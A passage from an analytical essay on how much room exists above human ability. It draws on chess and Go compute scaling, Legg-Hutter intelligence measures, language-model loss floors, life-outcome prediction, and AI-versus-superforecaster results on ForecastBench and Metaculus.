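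The width of the range of human ability also depends on the task. Careful adults all play noughts and crosses equally well, while most people can contribute nothing to research in mathematics. Listing feats that only a handful of people could manage, such as discovering general relativity, does not show that the range is wide. Those feats are picked from the very top of the range, so the list would look the same however narrow the range was.

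### Single minds and groups with tools

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman object to comparing single minds at all. They borrow the idea of universality from the theory of computing. Many simple devices can carry out only some calculations, but any device past a certain threshold can run any program if it has enough time and memory, so all such devices can compute the same things. Even a grid of simple cells, each updated by a fixed rule that depends only on its neighbours, can simulate any computer if the grid is large enough. Past the threshold, the limit is the resources of the whole system, and making each cell more capable adds little.

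Barak and Edelman think humanity passed a threshold of this kind when it acquired language. In their view, Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he had more earlier work to build on, and the scientific revolution raised economic output about 10,000-fold even though people had the same brains as hunter-gatherers. An AI system would therefore have to beat groups of people who use computers and other AI systems. Barak and Edelman apply this argument mainly to long-term strategy.

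The analogy's weakness is that universality doesn't account for speed. Two groups may be able to compute the same things but differ enormously in how much they get done in a given time. A hall full of clerks could in principle carry out every calculation of a modern chess program by hand, but they would not finish a single game.

AI systems can also form groups. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence: a mind much faster than ours, a collective of many minds, and a mind of better quality. Barak and Edelman compare the first two to faster processors and more processors, and find the third ill-defined. A developer can copy a trained system with everything it has learned, which no human organisation can do with its best employee.

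*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, includes a comparison with groups of humans in its definition of superintelligence. As an illustration, a superintelligence would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do it perhaps ten times faster. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because without a fixed date they could win any contest by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

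How far a system can surpass people also depends on the tools those people use. Someone multiplying large numbers in her head performs far below the best possible level, but with a calculator she already reaches it.

### A ceiling on intelligence in general

Genewein and colleagues ground the phrase "more intelligent" in the Legg-Hutter score, which two of the report's authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed in 2007. It is a weighted total of an agent's results on every task that a computer could generate:

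score = sum over all computable tasks of 2^−K × expected reward on the task

K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the task. Rewards have an upper limit, so the total stays finite. Simpler tasks count for more, and a task whose program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight. High performance in one complicated domain therefore adds little to the score, which is consistent with the decision not to call AlphaGo, which plays only Go, a superintelligence.

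The highest possible score belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights as it observes, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. So general intelligence has a ceiling, just as a single task does. No computer can run AIXI exactly or calculate the score, so nobody can say how far below the ceiling people are. The score is also an average, so it wouldn't show how much room for improvement any single task has. Genewein and colleagues note that with brute-force approximations of AIXI, the computing needed for each equal gain in score grows very rapidly.

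They also list fundamental limits that bind any system, however intelligent:

- Physics limits how fast signals travel, how much information fits into a region of space, and how fast and how cheaply a computer can run.
- Experiments on living things, economies or the weather take real time whenever a simulation isn't precise enough to replace them.
- Building anything takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter may be impossible to produce.
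- Observations are incomplete and have finite precision, which limits both prediction and control.
- Some problems need impractical amounts of computing, which is where the question of P versus NP belongs.
- No general procedure can answer every mathematical question.

Genewein and colleagues admit that these limits do not easily settle whether a specific feat is possible, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the climate. For example, under the Landauer principle, one of the physical limits, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. To judge from this whether ageing can be cured, one would have to know how many bits the search for a cure must erase, and nobody does.

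### Chess and Go

Games are the best source of numbers, because the rules determine the best possible play and ratings continue past the human record. The strongest chess program in 2021, Stockfish 13, had an Elo rating of 3547, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). The highest human rating ever reached is 2882. With a lead of 665 points, the program would be expected to score about 98% against that player at his peak. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts the best engines above 3600. Human ratings start at around 800 for a beginner, so programs have extended the human range by roughly a third.

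The gap in Go is wider. Thompson and colleagues rate AlphaGo Zero at 5135 and the human champion at 3800, which means the human would win about one game in 2,200. These comparisons are rough because programs earn their ratings largely against other programs and play humans too rarely to align the two rating scales reliably.

Each step up costs a lot of computing because of the way these programs look ahead. Suppose a player has ten possible moves at every turn. Looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 sequences of moves, and looking six turns ahead means examining a million. Every further turn multiplies the work by ten:

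turns of lookahead = log(sequences examined) / log(moves per turn)

If each further turn of search adds about the same number of rating points, the rating grows with the logarithm of the computing used. A better algorithm ignores hopeless moves, so it has fewer moves to consider per turn and can search more turns ahead with the same computing. Genewein and colleagues stress that brute-force search fails in chess, as it does in almost every realistic domain, and that the breakthroughs came from more efficient search.

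Historically, chess programs gained 242 Elo points with each tenfold increase in computing. That is 73 points per doubling, enough to score about 60% against a version with half the computing. IBM's Deep Blue team, whose machine beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, assumed 200 points per tenfold increase in its planning, or 60 per doubling. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* gives 30 to 60 points per doubling of hardware. The historical figure is probably higher because newer programs had better algorithms as well as faster machines.

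Each tenfold increase in computing adds 242 rating points in chess, so crossing the whole human range, from 800 to 2882, takes about 400 million times as much computing. This helps explain why chess programs took half a century to cross it, even though human brains are so alike. Years are a poor measure of a range's width because developers added computing at different speeds, about 38% a year in chess and 95% a year in Go.

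AI Impacts compares this with a very rough estimate that doubling a brain's size adds about 300 points. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. With a correlation of one third between size and intelligence, that suggests a gain of about two standard deviations in intelligence. The last step, from intelligence to chess, relies on a book's estimate that AI Impacts itself calls unjustified. If brains did scale several times better than chess hardware, that would support Yudkowsky, but the calculation extrapolates a weak correlation far beyond the range of human brain sizes.

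### Whether the gain shrinks at the top

According to a 2018 post by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the Elo ratings of chess computers rose at a nearly constant rate for more than 30 years, while both computing and algorithms improved exponentially.

The picture changes if we ask how often the program wins. Take an opponent of equal strength who stays the same while the program's computing grows at the historical exchange rate:

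| Computing | Expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| same as at the start | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 10 times as much | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 100 times as much | 94% | 16 to 1 |
| 1,000 times as much | 98.5% | 65 to 1 |

The first tenfold increase adds 30 percentage points to the win rate and the third adds about four, but each multiplies the odds of winning by four and adds 242 Elo points. A developer who only wants to beat this one opponent therefore has reason to stop early, while one who faces ever stronger opponents benefits fully from each increase.

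At some level the Elo gain has to shrink as well if perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, because near-perfect programs would then draw almost all their games. Nobody has solved chess, but most experts expect a draw. If the better of two programs wins 10% of their games and draws the rest, it scores 55%, a difference of only 35 Elo points. If it wins 2%, the difference is seven points, and more computing won't widen it unless the weaker program makes more mistakes. Organisers of engine tournaments often start games from unbalanced positions to make a win more likely, though this changes the task.

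A long run of draws could mean that both programs are close to perfect, or that they share a weakness neither can exploit. Ratings don't show which is true. In chess endings with seven pieces or fewer, programs can be compared exactly with perfect play, because computers have solved all of those endings. Some of the forced wins take hundreds of moves, and strong players can make little sense of them. In those positions, at least, human experts had not suspected how much room there was for better play.

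In Go, the player who moves second usually receives compensation that includes half a point, so draws hardly ever occur and this cap on ratings doesn't apply. That may partly explain why programs are so much further ahead of people in Go than in chess. Nobody knows how far the best Go programs are from perfect play either. When a new program beats the old champion, we learn that there was room to improve, but not how much is left.

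### Games with no headroom, and games with luck

Noughts and crosses has at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares. A phone can check every one of them, so more computing power can't improve its play.

Poker is different again because good moves reliably improve a player's chances, but any single result depends heavily on the cards. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who class poker among the domains that are "both highly valid and substantially uncertain".

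Luck can hide a strong poker player's skill for thousands of hands. Suppose she wins an average of five big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 100 big blinds over those 100 hands. (A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.) Her expected total winnings grow in proportion to the number of hands, but the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of that number. Her chance of being ahead is therefore 52% after 100 hands, 69% after 10,000 and 94% after 100,000.

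A program with twice her advantage would need only a quarter as many hands to reach the same certainty, but it would still be ahead after 100 hands only 54% of the time. It would be hard to tell a superhuman player from a competent one in an evening of play, but a company running the program on thousands of tables would see the difference in its accounts within hours.

### Five domains, one pattern

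To find out whether the pattern in chess holds for economically valuable work, Thompson and colleagues collected data on weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration as well as the two games. For each domain, they plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line. They used the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for as their estimate of how much computing power explains.

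| Domain | Gain from ten times the computing | Share explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecast, three days ahead | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% | 22 |
| Predicting a protein's folded shape | 6.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 | 87% | 5 |
| BP's exploratory offshore drilling | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

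Across all their measures, including forecasts up to seven days ahead, the shares ranged from 49% to 94%. Steady gains in every domain required exponential growth in computing power.

The evidence is much stronger for some rows than for others. About 200 publications on protein folding yielded only five data points because so few reported how much computing they used. The study was meant to include four oil companies, but two had too little data and a third's numbers looked implausible, which left only BP. The BP figure should also be read alongside the finding that, with the same amount of computing, drilling success fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easier wells ran out.

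A bigger problem is that computing power can "explain" performance statistically without causing it. Both rose over the decades, but so did the quality of algorithms, the amount of data and the experience of the engineers. A line relating computing power to performance would fit well even if these other factors caused much of the improvement. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers have tested the effect directly. The US weather service, for example, can let a forecast run for twice the permitted time to see whether it improves, before paying for a faster machine.

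Such tests show that computing helps, but they don't show that it accounts for 88% of the progress in chess. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. Deep Blue needed massively more computing to reach that level a few years later, which makes it hard to see how everything besides computing could account for only 12% of the improvement. In their conclusion, however, they credit computing together with the changes in algorithms needed to use it, and the 88% figure is plausible if it covers both.

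Three of the five measures also have a fixed limit. A success rate can't exceed 100%, the protein scale stops at 100, and a temperature error can't fall below zero. The three-day error was 3.0 degrees in 2017, so the straight line would reach zero after nine more tenfold increases, but chaos in the atmosphere would make the line wrong long before then. The logarithmic rule describes progress in the middle of the range but is little help in predicting what happens near the limit.

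### Computing at the time of reasoning

Chess programs can use computing to judge a position more carefully or to look further ahead. Developers of language models now have a similar choice between training a larger model and letting a model use more computing on each question, by writing out a longer chain of reasoning or trying several approaches. Genewein and colleagues describe the second option as a way to raise capability that is partly independent of model size, though very large models need more computing for each line of reasoning. This fits with the finding in *Think Fast* that time horizons grew only about half as fast when models could not write out their reasoning.

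Returns to this kind of computing aren't always logarithmic. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of independent attempts. Its chance of solving the problem at least once is just under 10% with ten attempts, 63% with 100, and almost 100% with 1,000. The first tenfold increase in computing raises the chance of success nearly tenfold, but going beyond 1,000 attempts adds almost nothing.

Making many attempts only works if something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the successful one. The attempts must also differ. If the problem requires an idea that the model never generates, more attempts won't solve it.

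Genewein and colleagues list recent results that took very large amounts of computing. One is a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In another, AI systems translated a 500,000-line program into a different programming language in under two weeks. These results show what AI systems can achieve with a lot of computing, but to plot how performance grows with computing, we would also need to know how much they could have achieved with a tenth as much.

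The price of a fixed piece of work is also falling. Genewein and colleagues expect better hardware and algorithms to cut it by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Ten years is a long time to extend such a trend, although the prices customers pay for a given benchmark score have recently fallen faster, by factors of five to 13 a year.

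A developer can run a search once and keep the benefit through training, as with AlphaZero. The program searches ahead to find a better move than its neural network would choose without searching, and the network is then trained to choose that move immediately. The next search starts from an improved network, so it gets further with the same amount of computation. Developers can train language models on their own best answers in a similar way. But repeating this naively can make a model worse, so developers need a way to filter out bad answers.

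### Steady progress from shrinking returns

A logarithmic return sounds discouraging, since every equal step costs a multiple of the last one. It still gives steady progress as long as computing grows exponentially. If

rating = a + b × log10(computing)

and computing is multiplied by g every year, the rating rises by b × log10(g) each year, which is a constant. In chess b is 242 and g was about 1.38, so the formula gives 34 points a year. The actual average was 37.6.

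Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth in effective computing for AI as a whole, counting a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra hardware. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much hardware performance, spending grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms need only a third as much computing for the same result. Multiplied together, these increase effective computing about 11-fold a year, which they round down to ten.

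With logarithmic returns, we can work out what a slowdown would do:

- If spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued, progress would fall to about 60% of its former pace.
- If algorithms stopped improving as well, it would fall to about a sixth.
- If the world merely added the same amount of computing every year, starting from one year's worth, the first tenfold increase would take nine years, the second another 90 and the third another 900.

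Thompson and colleagues worry most about Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing. They estimate that gaining 100 Elo points requires 2.6 times as much computing. While computing gets cheaper, users barely notice the increase. Spending on chess hardware peaked with Deep Blue's matches against Kasparov and then fell, while programs kept improving. If computing stopped getting cheaper and algorithms stopped improving, a gain of 100 points would multiply the cost by 2.6, and a gain of 500 would multiply it by 116. Many users would stop paying well before they reached the ceiling of the task.

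Small, steady gains can still add up to a dramatic change on a particular task. In the item-response example, a system needed five more units of ability, or about 870 Elo points, to reach an even chance on the very hard task. If ability grew with computing at the same rate as in chess, that gain would require roughly 4,000 times as much computing, which takes a little over three and a half years at a tenfold increase per year. A user who checked the task only occasionally would see almost no progress and then sudden success. There is no strong reason to expect the rate from chess to hold elsewhere, and if each tenfold increase in computing added half as many Elo points, the wait would double.

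All of this assumes that computing grows independently of the AI system. Princeton CITP asks what would happen if AI systems designed their own successors, with returns like those in chess. In its model, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Intelligence after time T is then proportional to about T × log(T), which is barely faster than linear growth, so there is no intelligence explosion.

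That result depends on what the logarithm applies to. Suppose instead that ability, measured on a scale like Elo, is the logarithm of effective computing, and that more able systems raise the annual growth rate of effective computing. If that rate rises in proportion to ability, ability grows exponentially, even though each equal step in ability still requires a multiple of the effective computing needed for the last. We can't use chess to test which model is right, because chess programs don't design their successors. Genewein and colleagues consider anything from gains that soon die out to explosive growth possible, and propose that researchers look for scaling laws of self-improvement that would let them forecast its course from its early stages.

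## What does more ability buy when the outcome is partly chance?

Every losing move in chess is avoidable in principle, so a program can keep improving by making fewer of them. But an election forecaster who gives a candidate a 70% chance may have judged that chance exactly right and still see the candidate lose.

### The two parts of a forecast's error

The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, lets us measure reducible and irreducible uncertainty separately. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

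Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 when it happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, which averages 0.21, and no other forecast does better. A forecaster who says 60% averages 0.22. For any true chance p and forecast f,

average score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the floor, which depends only on the event. Better reasoning can shrink the second term to zero. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25 on average, so in this example better judgement can improve the score by at most 0.04.

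Luck easily hides differences this small. On 50 independent questions of this kind, the forecaster who says 60% beats the perfect forecaster about 22% of the time. The perfect forecaster's expected lead reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only after roughly 320 questions.

New information can lower the floor. Suppose 70% of patients recover from an illness, and a new blood test sorts them into a group with a 95% chance of recovery, containing about 72% of the patients, and a group with a 5% chance. Within either group the floor is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The test therefore lowers the best possible score from 0.21 to 0.05. Without the test, perfect reasoning would improve the 60% forecaster's score by only 0.01. The gain from the test comes from measurement, as with the camera that films the coin, although a more able system might help by working out which blood test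 to develop.

A floor on error can also look lower than it is. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed very accurate in Epic's own tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, where that information comes too late to be useful, the tool missed two thirds of the cases.

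### The floor in language models

Language models spend most of their training predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Their error, called the loss, is the average surprise per token: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers have found that it follows a formula with the same two parts:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

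N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. A/N^a is the error from the model being too small, and B/D^b is the error from having too little training text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E is the error that remains because the text itself is partly unpredictable.

The best-known estimate of these constants dates from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla. They put E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives it a loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 is removable. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, would need about 100 times the computation.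 The removable part would halve, but the total loss would fall by only 6%, to 1.81.

Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI re-estimated the constants in 2024 from data they recovered from the original paper's graphs. Their floor is higher, at 1.82, which means only 0.16 of Chinchilla's loss was removable. The two estimates of Chinchilla's room for improvement differ by more than a third, even though they come from nearly the same data. Both teams extrapolated to the floor from models with losses well above it, and a small change in the fitted curve can shift the estimated floor by a large fraction of the removable loss.

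A model can also have much left to learn when its remaining loss is small. The loss averages over every token, and most tokens are easy or arbitrary. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on whether the model has understood a proof, and understanding it lowers the loss on that token by 3. The average loss falls by only 0.003, which is hard to notice on a graph, even though a mathematician would care more about whether the model understood the proof than about everything else in the text.

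E, like the Brier floor, depends on the information the model is given. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines E as the uncertainty about the right output that remains once the input is known. It divides the shortfall from perfect reliability into a part that more context could remove and a part that nothing can remove. A formal proof has neither part, because the problem statement determines the answer. A medical diagnosis has the removable part, since more tests would help. Creative writing has the irremovable part, because readers want different things and no single output is correct.

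As evidence, Majumdar compares benchmarks on which the leading models have similar scores. In mathematics those scores are nearly perfect, while in writing most are well below that. This fits his account, but it would also happen if the human or automated grading of the writing were inconsistent, or if all the leading models shared the same weaknesses.

### Predicting people's lives

The Fragile Families Challenge, reported by Salganik and colleagues in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), is the best-known attempt to measure how predictable individual lives are. In it, 160 research teams used data on 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 variables per family, collected between a child's birth and age nine. They tried to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and grit, whether the family had been evicted, its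 material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or had taken part in job training. The organisers held back part of the data to score the predictions.

They scored the entries by R-squared, the fraction by which predictions reduce squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. (In the blood-test example, R-squared is 0.77.) The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R-squared uses squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error is only 11% smaller, and 0.05 means it is less than 3% smaller. The winners were only slightly better than a simple regression with four predictors chosen by a sociologist.

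Better predictions than these may be possible, because the teams could learn from only about 2,100 families, which is very few for 13,000 variables. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the predictions had missed. They divide the error into learning error, which more families or better algorithms could reduce, and irreducible error, which includes the effects of events after the data were collected, circumstances that no survey question covered, and answers too crude to capture what mattered. A more capable system could reduce the learning error, especially if it had general knowledge about families from other sources, but it couldn't learn from data collected when a child was nine that a family member would die when the child was 13.

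Larger datasets have made some outcomes more predictable. Savcisens and colleagues (2024), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, trained a model called life2vec on the records of about six million people in Denmark, treating each life as a sequence of jobs, incomes, addresses and diagnoses. In a test group aged 35 to 65, half of whom died within four years, the model correctly predicted whether a person would die 78% of the time. Far fewer people of this age die in the general population. If 2% died, and the model were right about 78% of those who died and 78% of those who survived, about 93% of the people it marked as likely to die would survive. The remaining 7% is still more than three times the base rate, which would interest an insurer.

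Shmatko and colleagues found something similar for illness in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025). Their model, trained on the medical histories of about 400,000 people in Britain, estimates the risk of more than 1,000 diseases. Given two people of similar age, only one of whom will develop a disease, it assigns that person the higher risk about 76% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. For predictions ten years ahead, the figure is about 70%. The model is about as accurate as existing models built for a single disease, so the main gain so far is that one model covers many diseases. Adding genetic data or blood tests could improve its accuracy even if the model got no better at reasoning.

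### Where competition removes the pattern

Traders in financial markets remove predictable price movements by exploiting them. If they can tell today that a share will be worth $110 next week, they buy until it costs nearly $110, and then only news they didn't foresee can move the price. A trader's earnings therefore depend on how far ahead of other traders she is, and an ability they all acquire earns her little. Some mispricing must remain, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980, because nobody would pay for research if prices already reflected everything it could reveal. AI forecasters do seem to find some mispriced bets on prediction markets, where people trade on whether events will happen. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the company FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on the $100,000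 it put into one such market, Kalshi, while a developer at another AI firm, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The developer's return is the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, out of a very large number of accounts, so it is a poor guide to what a good AI trader would normally earn.

### A prediction about world events

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that in "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", "particularly teams of humans and ...". This is because they think these events have a high "irreducible error" and human performance is "essentially near that limit". They add that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, where, for instance, events given a 70% chance don't happen 70% of the time.

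A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that the best amateur forecasters, called superforecasters, can tell what will happen from what won't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters can 60 days ahead. Much of what looks like chance to an ordinary forecaster is therefore predictable to a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that this improvement stops at about the level of the superforecasters.

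ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, compares AI systems with superforecasters directly. Its dataset questions are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. Its market questions come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. In its earlier *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. It expected AI to match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

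In July 2026 the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, uses several language models that search for news, split each question into smaller ones and combine their forecasts. The superforecasters' lead over it had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally good, the superforecasters would lead by at least that much 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute notes that the evidence favours parity over an AI lead.

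ForecastBench now converts Brier scores to an index on which an uninformed guess scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range*, the AI company Lightning Rod reported overall scores from about that time of 69.3 for the superforecasters and 67.7 for its own model, which ranked fourth. These correspond to Brier scores of about 0.094 and 0.104, the same difference as between the scores for saying 70% and 60% in the first example.

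On market questions, Cassi's system scored one index point higher than the superforecasters, 76.6 against 75.6 (Brier scores of about 0.055 and 0.060), according to *The Copier Line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's published data. However, the human score rests on only 57 resolved market questions, compared with 521 dataset questions. Copying the market price would have scored 70.9, and *The Copier Line* finds that none of the more than 500 forecasters it tested demonstrably beats that strategy. If 57 questions are too few to reliably separate superforecasters from someone who copies the price, a gap of 4.7 points, they are also too few to show that Cassi's system is better than the superforecasters.

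The human predictions in this comparison are also two years old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with people's past performance on different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute that runs ForecastBench also lists the old baseline among its caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

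In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters a Brier score of about 0.039 on market questions. By August their score was about 0.060, although they had made no new forecasts. Either more of their old questions had resolved or the adjustment for difficulty had changed. The change in their score was about four times the current gap between them and the best AI system.

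In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment also objects that many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to numbers helps more than judgement, so they don't test geopolitical forecasting. It adds that developers can enter new systems every two weeks, which gives them many chances to beat the human score by luck.

### Live contests

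Live contests avoid the problem of the old baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a seasonal Metaculus Cup, and on 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. In the spring, humans had finished first and second. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system alone in less than 150 hours and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

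Luck is a less likely explanation for three AI systems finishing in the top five than for a single win. Still, a Cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, and hundreds of people enter, so the winner nearly always needs some luck as well as skill. The human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and they compete as individuals. The Cup also rewards those who are closest to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can check the news every day over people who may get bored of doing so. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

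Another Metaculus contest, FutureEval, comes much closer to the conditions that Narayanan and Kapoor set. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same new questions, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer divided by the probability the professionals gave. If the professionals gave the correct answer 70%, a bot team that gave it 57% would score about −20, and one that gave it 69% would score about −1.4.

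The table combines earlier results from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* with the latest from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last interval is a rough estimate based on Wilson's p-value of 0.935.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
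| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The bots have closed nearly all of the gap with the professionals, but they haven't yet finished ahead. The spring contest had 99 shared questions, and given how much scores varied, it would take about 800 to show that a lead of 1.25 points wasn't luck. Metaculus reports that the professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer.

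These results don't refute the prediction. On ForecastBench, the AI systems match an old human baseline over a broad mix of questions, and in the Cup they beat individuals, many of them amateurs. In the contest that best matches the prediction's conditions, the human team is still very slightly ahead. But the prediction is that AI will never do meaningfully better, and a bot team whose score rose from −20 to about zero in little more than a year may keep improving. A clear win against a team of current professionals on several hundred geopolitical questions would refute the prediction.

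Even that test has a loophole, because human forecasters already use AI for much of their research. If a language model counts as one of the "simple automated tools", every improvement in AI can also improve the forecasts of the humans it competes with. The prediction can then fail only if humans using AI forecast worse than the AI does alone.

### How far below the best forecasters the floor lies

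The AI systems and people could perform equally well and both still be far from the limit set by chance. Some of the bots' known faults suggest that the bots, at least, haven't reached it. Telling the Future notes that they can't open some web pages that people can read, sometimes misapply probability and can be too confident in their reasoning.

Daniel Reeves has argued that forecasts are already close to the limit that chance sets on their accuracy. In a study he co-wrote in 2010, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on cinema takings. If the pooled judgement of many motivated traders adds so little to a few obvious facts, perhaps there is little more that a better forecaster could predict.

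Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a bad place to look for room to improve forecasts. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a sport with predictable winners. In the football data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than saying 50% every time. On Metaculus questions, which are mostly geopolitical, professional forecasters were 0.13 better than that baseline. Part of the difference comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. The scores therefore show that geopolitics is more predictable than football, but not how much the professionals could still improve.

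Alexander then makes a rough estimate of the limit. He uses a scale on which the average person scores 0, the best AI forecasters 30, professional superforecasters 35 and perfect foresight about 100, and asks where AI would level off under three assumptions:

- If AI improves on the best humans by as much as Reeves's markets improved on simple statistics, it reaches 56.
- If it improves on them by as much as Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, improved on ordinary superforecasters, it reaches 65.
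- If the best humans are as far from perfect forecasting as grandmasters seem to be from perfect chess, it reaches 85.

On questions where the market probability is 50%, these systems would on average give 54%, 56% and 62% to the events that happen. These averages understate the gain. A well-calibrated forecaster who averages 54% might give 64% on half of the questions and 36% on the other half, which lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.23. An average of 62% lowers it to 0.19. Alexander describes some of his conversions as napkin maths, and the chess comparison is the weakest of the three because chess has no dice and no hidden information. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%.

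His estimate concerns forecasts made a few months ahead. Over longer periods, more of the outcome depends on events that haven't started yet, and in some systems small errors grow exponentially. The Cup's questions resolve within about four months, and competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested them properly over several years.

AI systems may also be useful where they can't make forecasts more accurate. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At those prices, a health ministry that could once afford only a national forecast of next winter's flu admissions could have one for every hospital and update it each morning.

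## How far ahead can anyone predict a chaotic system?

Detailed weather simulations become useless after about ten days, according to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023). Beyond that point, the historical average for the time of year gives a better forecast. Meteorologists understand the physics of air well and measure the atmosphere around the clock, but the atmosphere is a chaotic system, which means that small errors in the starting state grow exponentially and detailed prediction fails after a finite time.

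### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the starting state is off by a small error d, which grows at a rate k. After a time t, the error is

d × e^(kt)

The forecast stays useful until the error reaches D, the largest error its user can tolerate. Setting d × e^(kT) equal to D and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/k) × ln(D/d)

If errors double every day, k is about 0.69 per day. A starting error of a thousandth of D then gives a horizon of 10 days, and a millionth of D gives 20. The second 10 days require measurements a thousand times more precise. Heninger and Johnson describe this as a logarithmic return to better measurement. In chess, exponential growth in computing made up for logarithmic returns, but measurement can't improve exponentially for as long, because it eventually reaches the scale of atoms.

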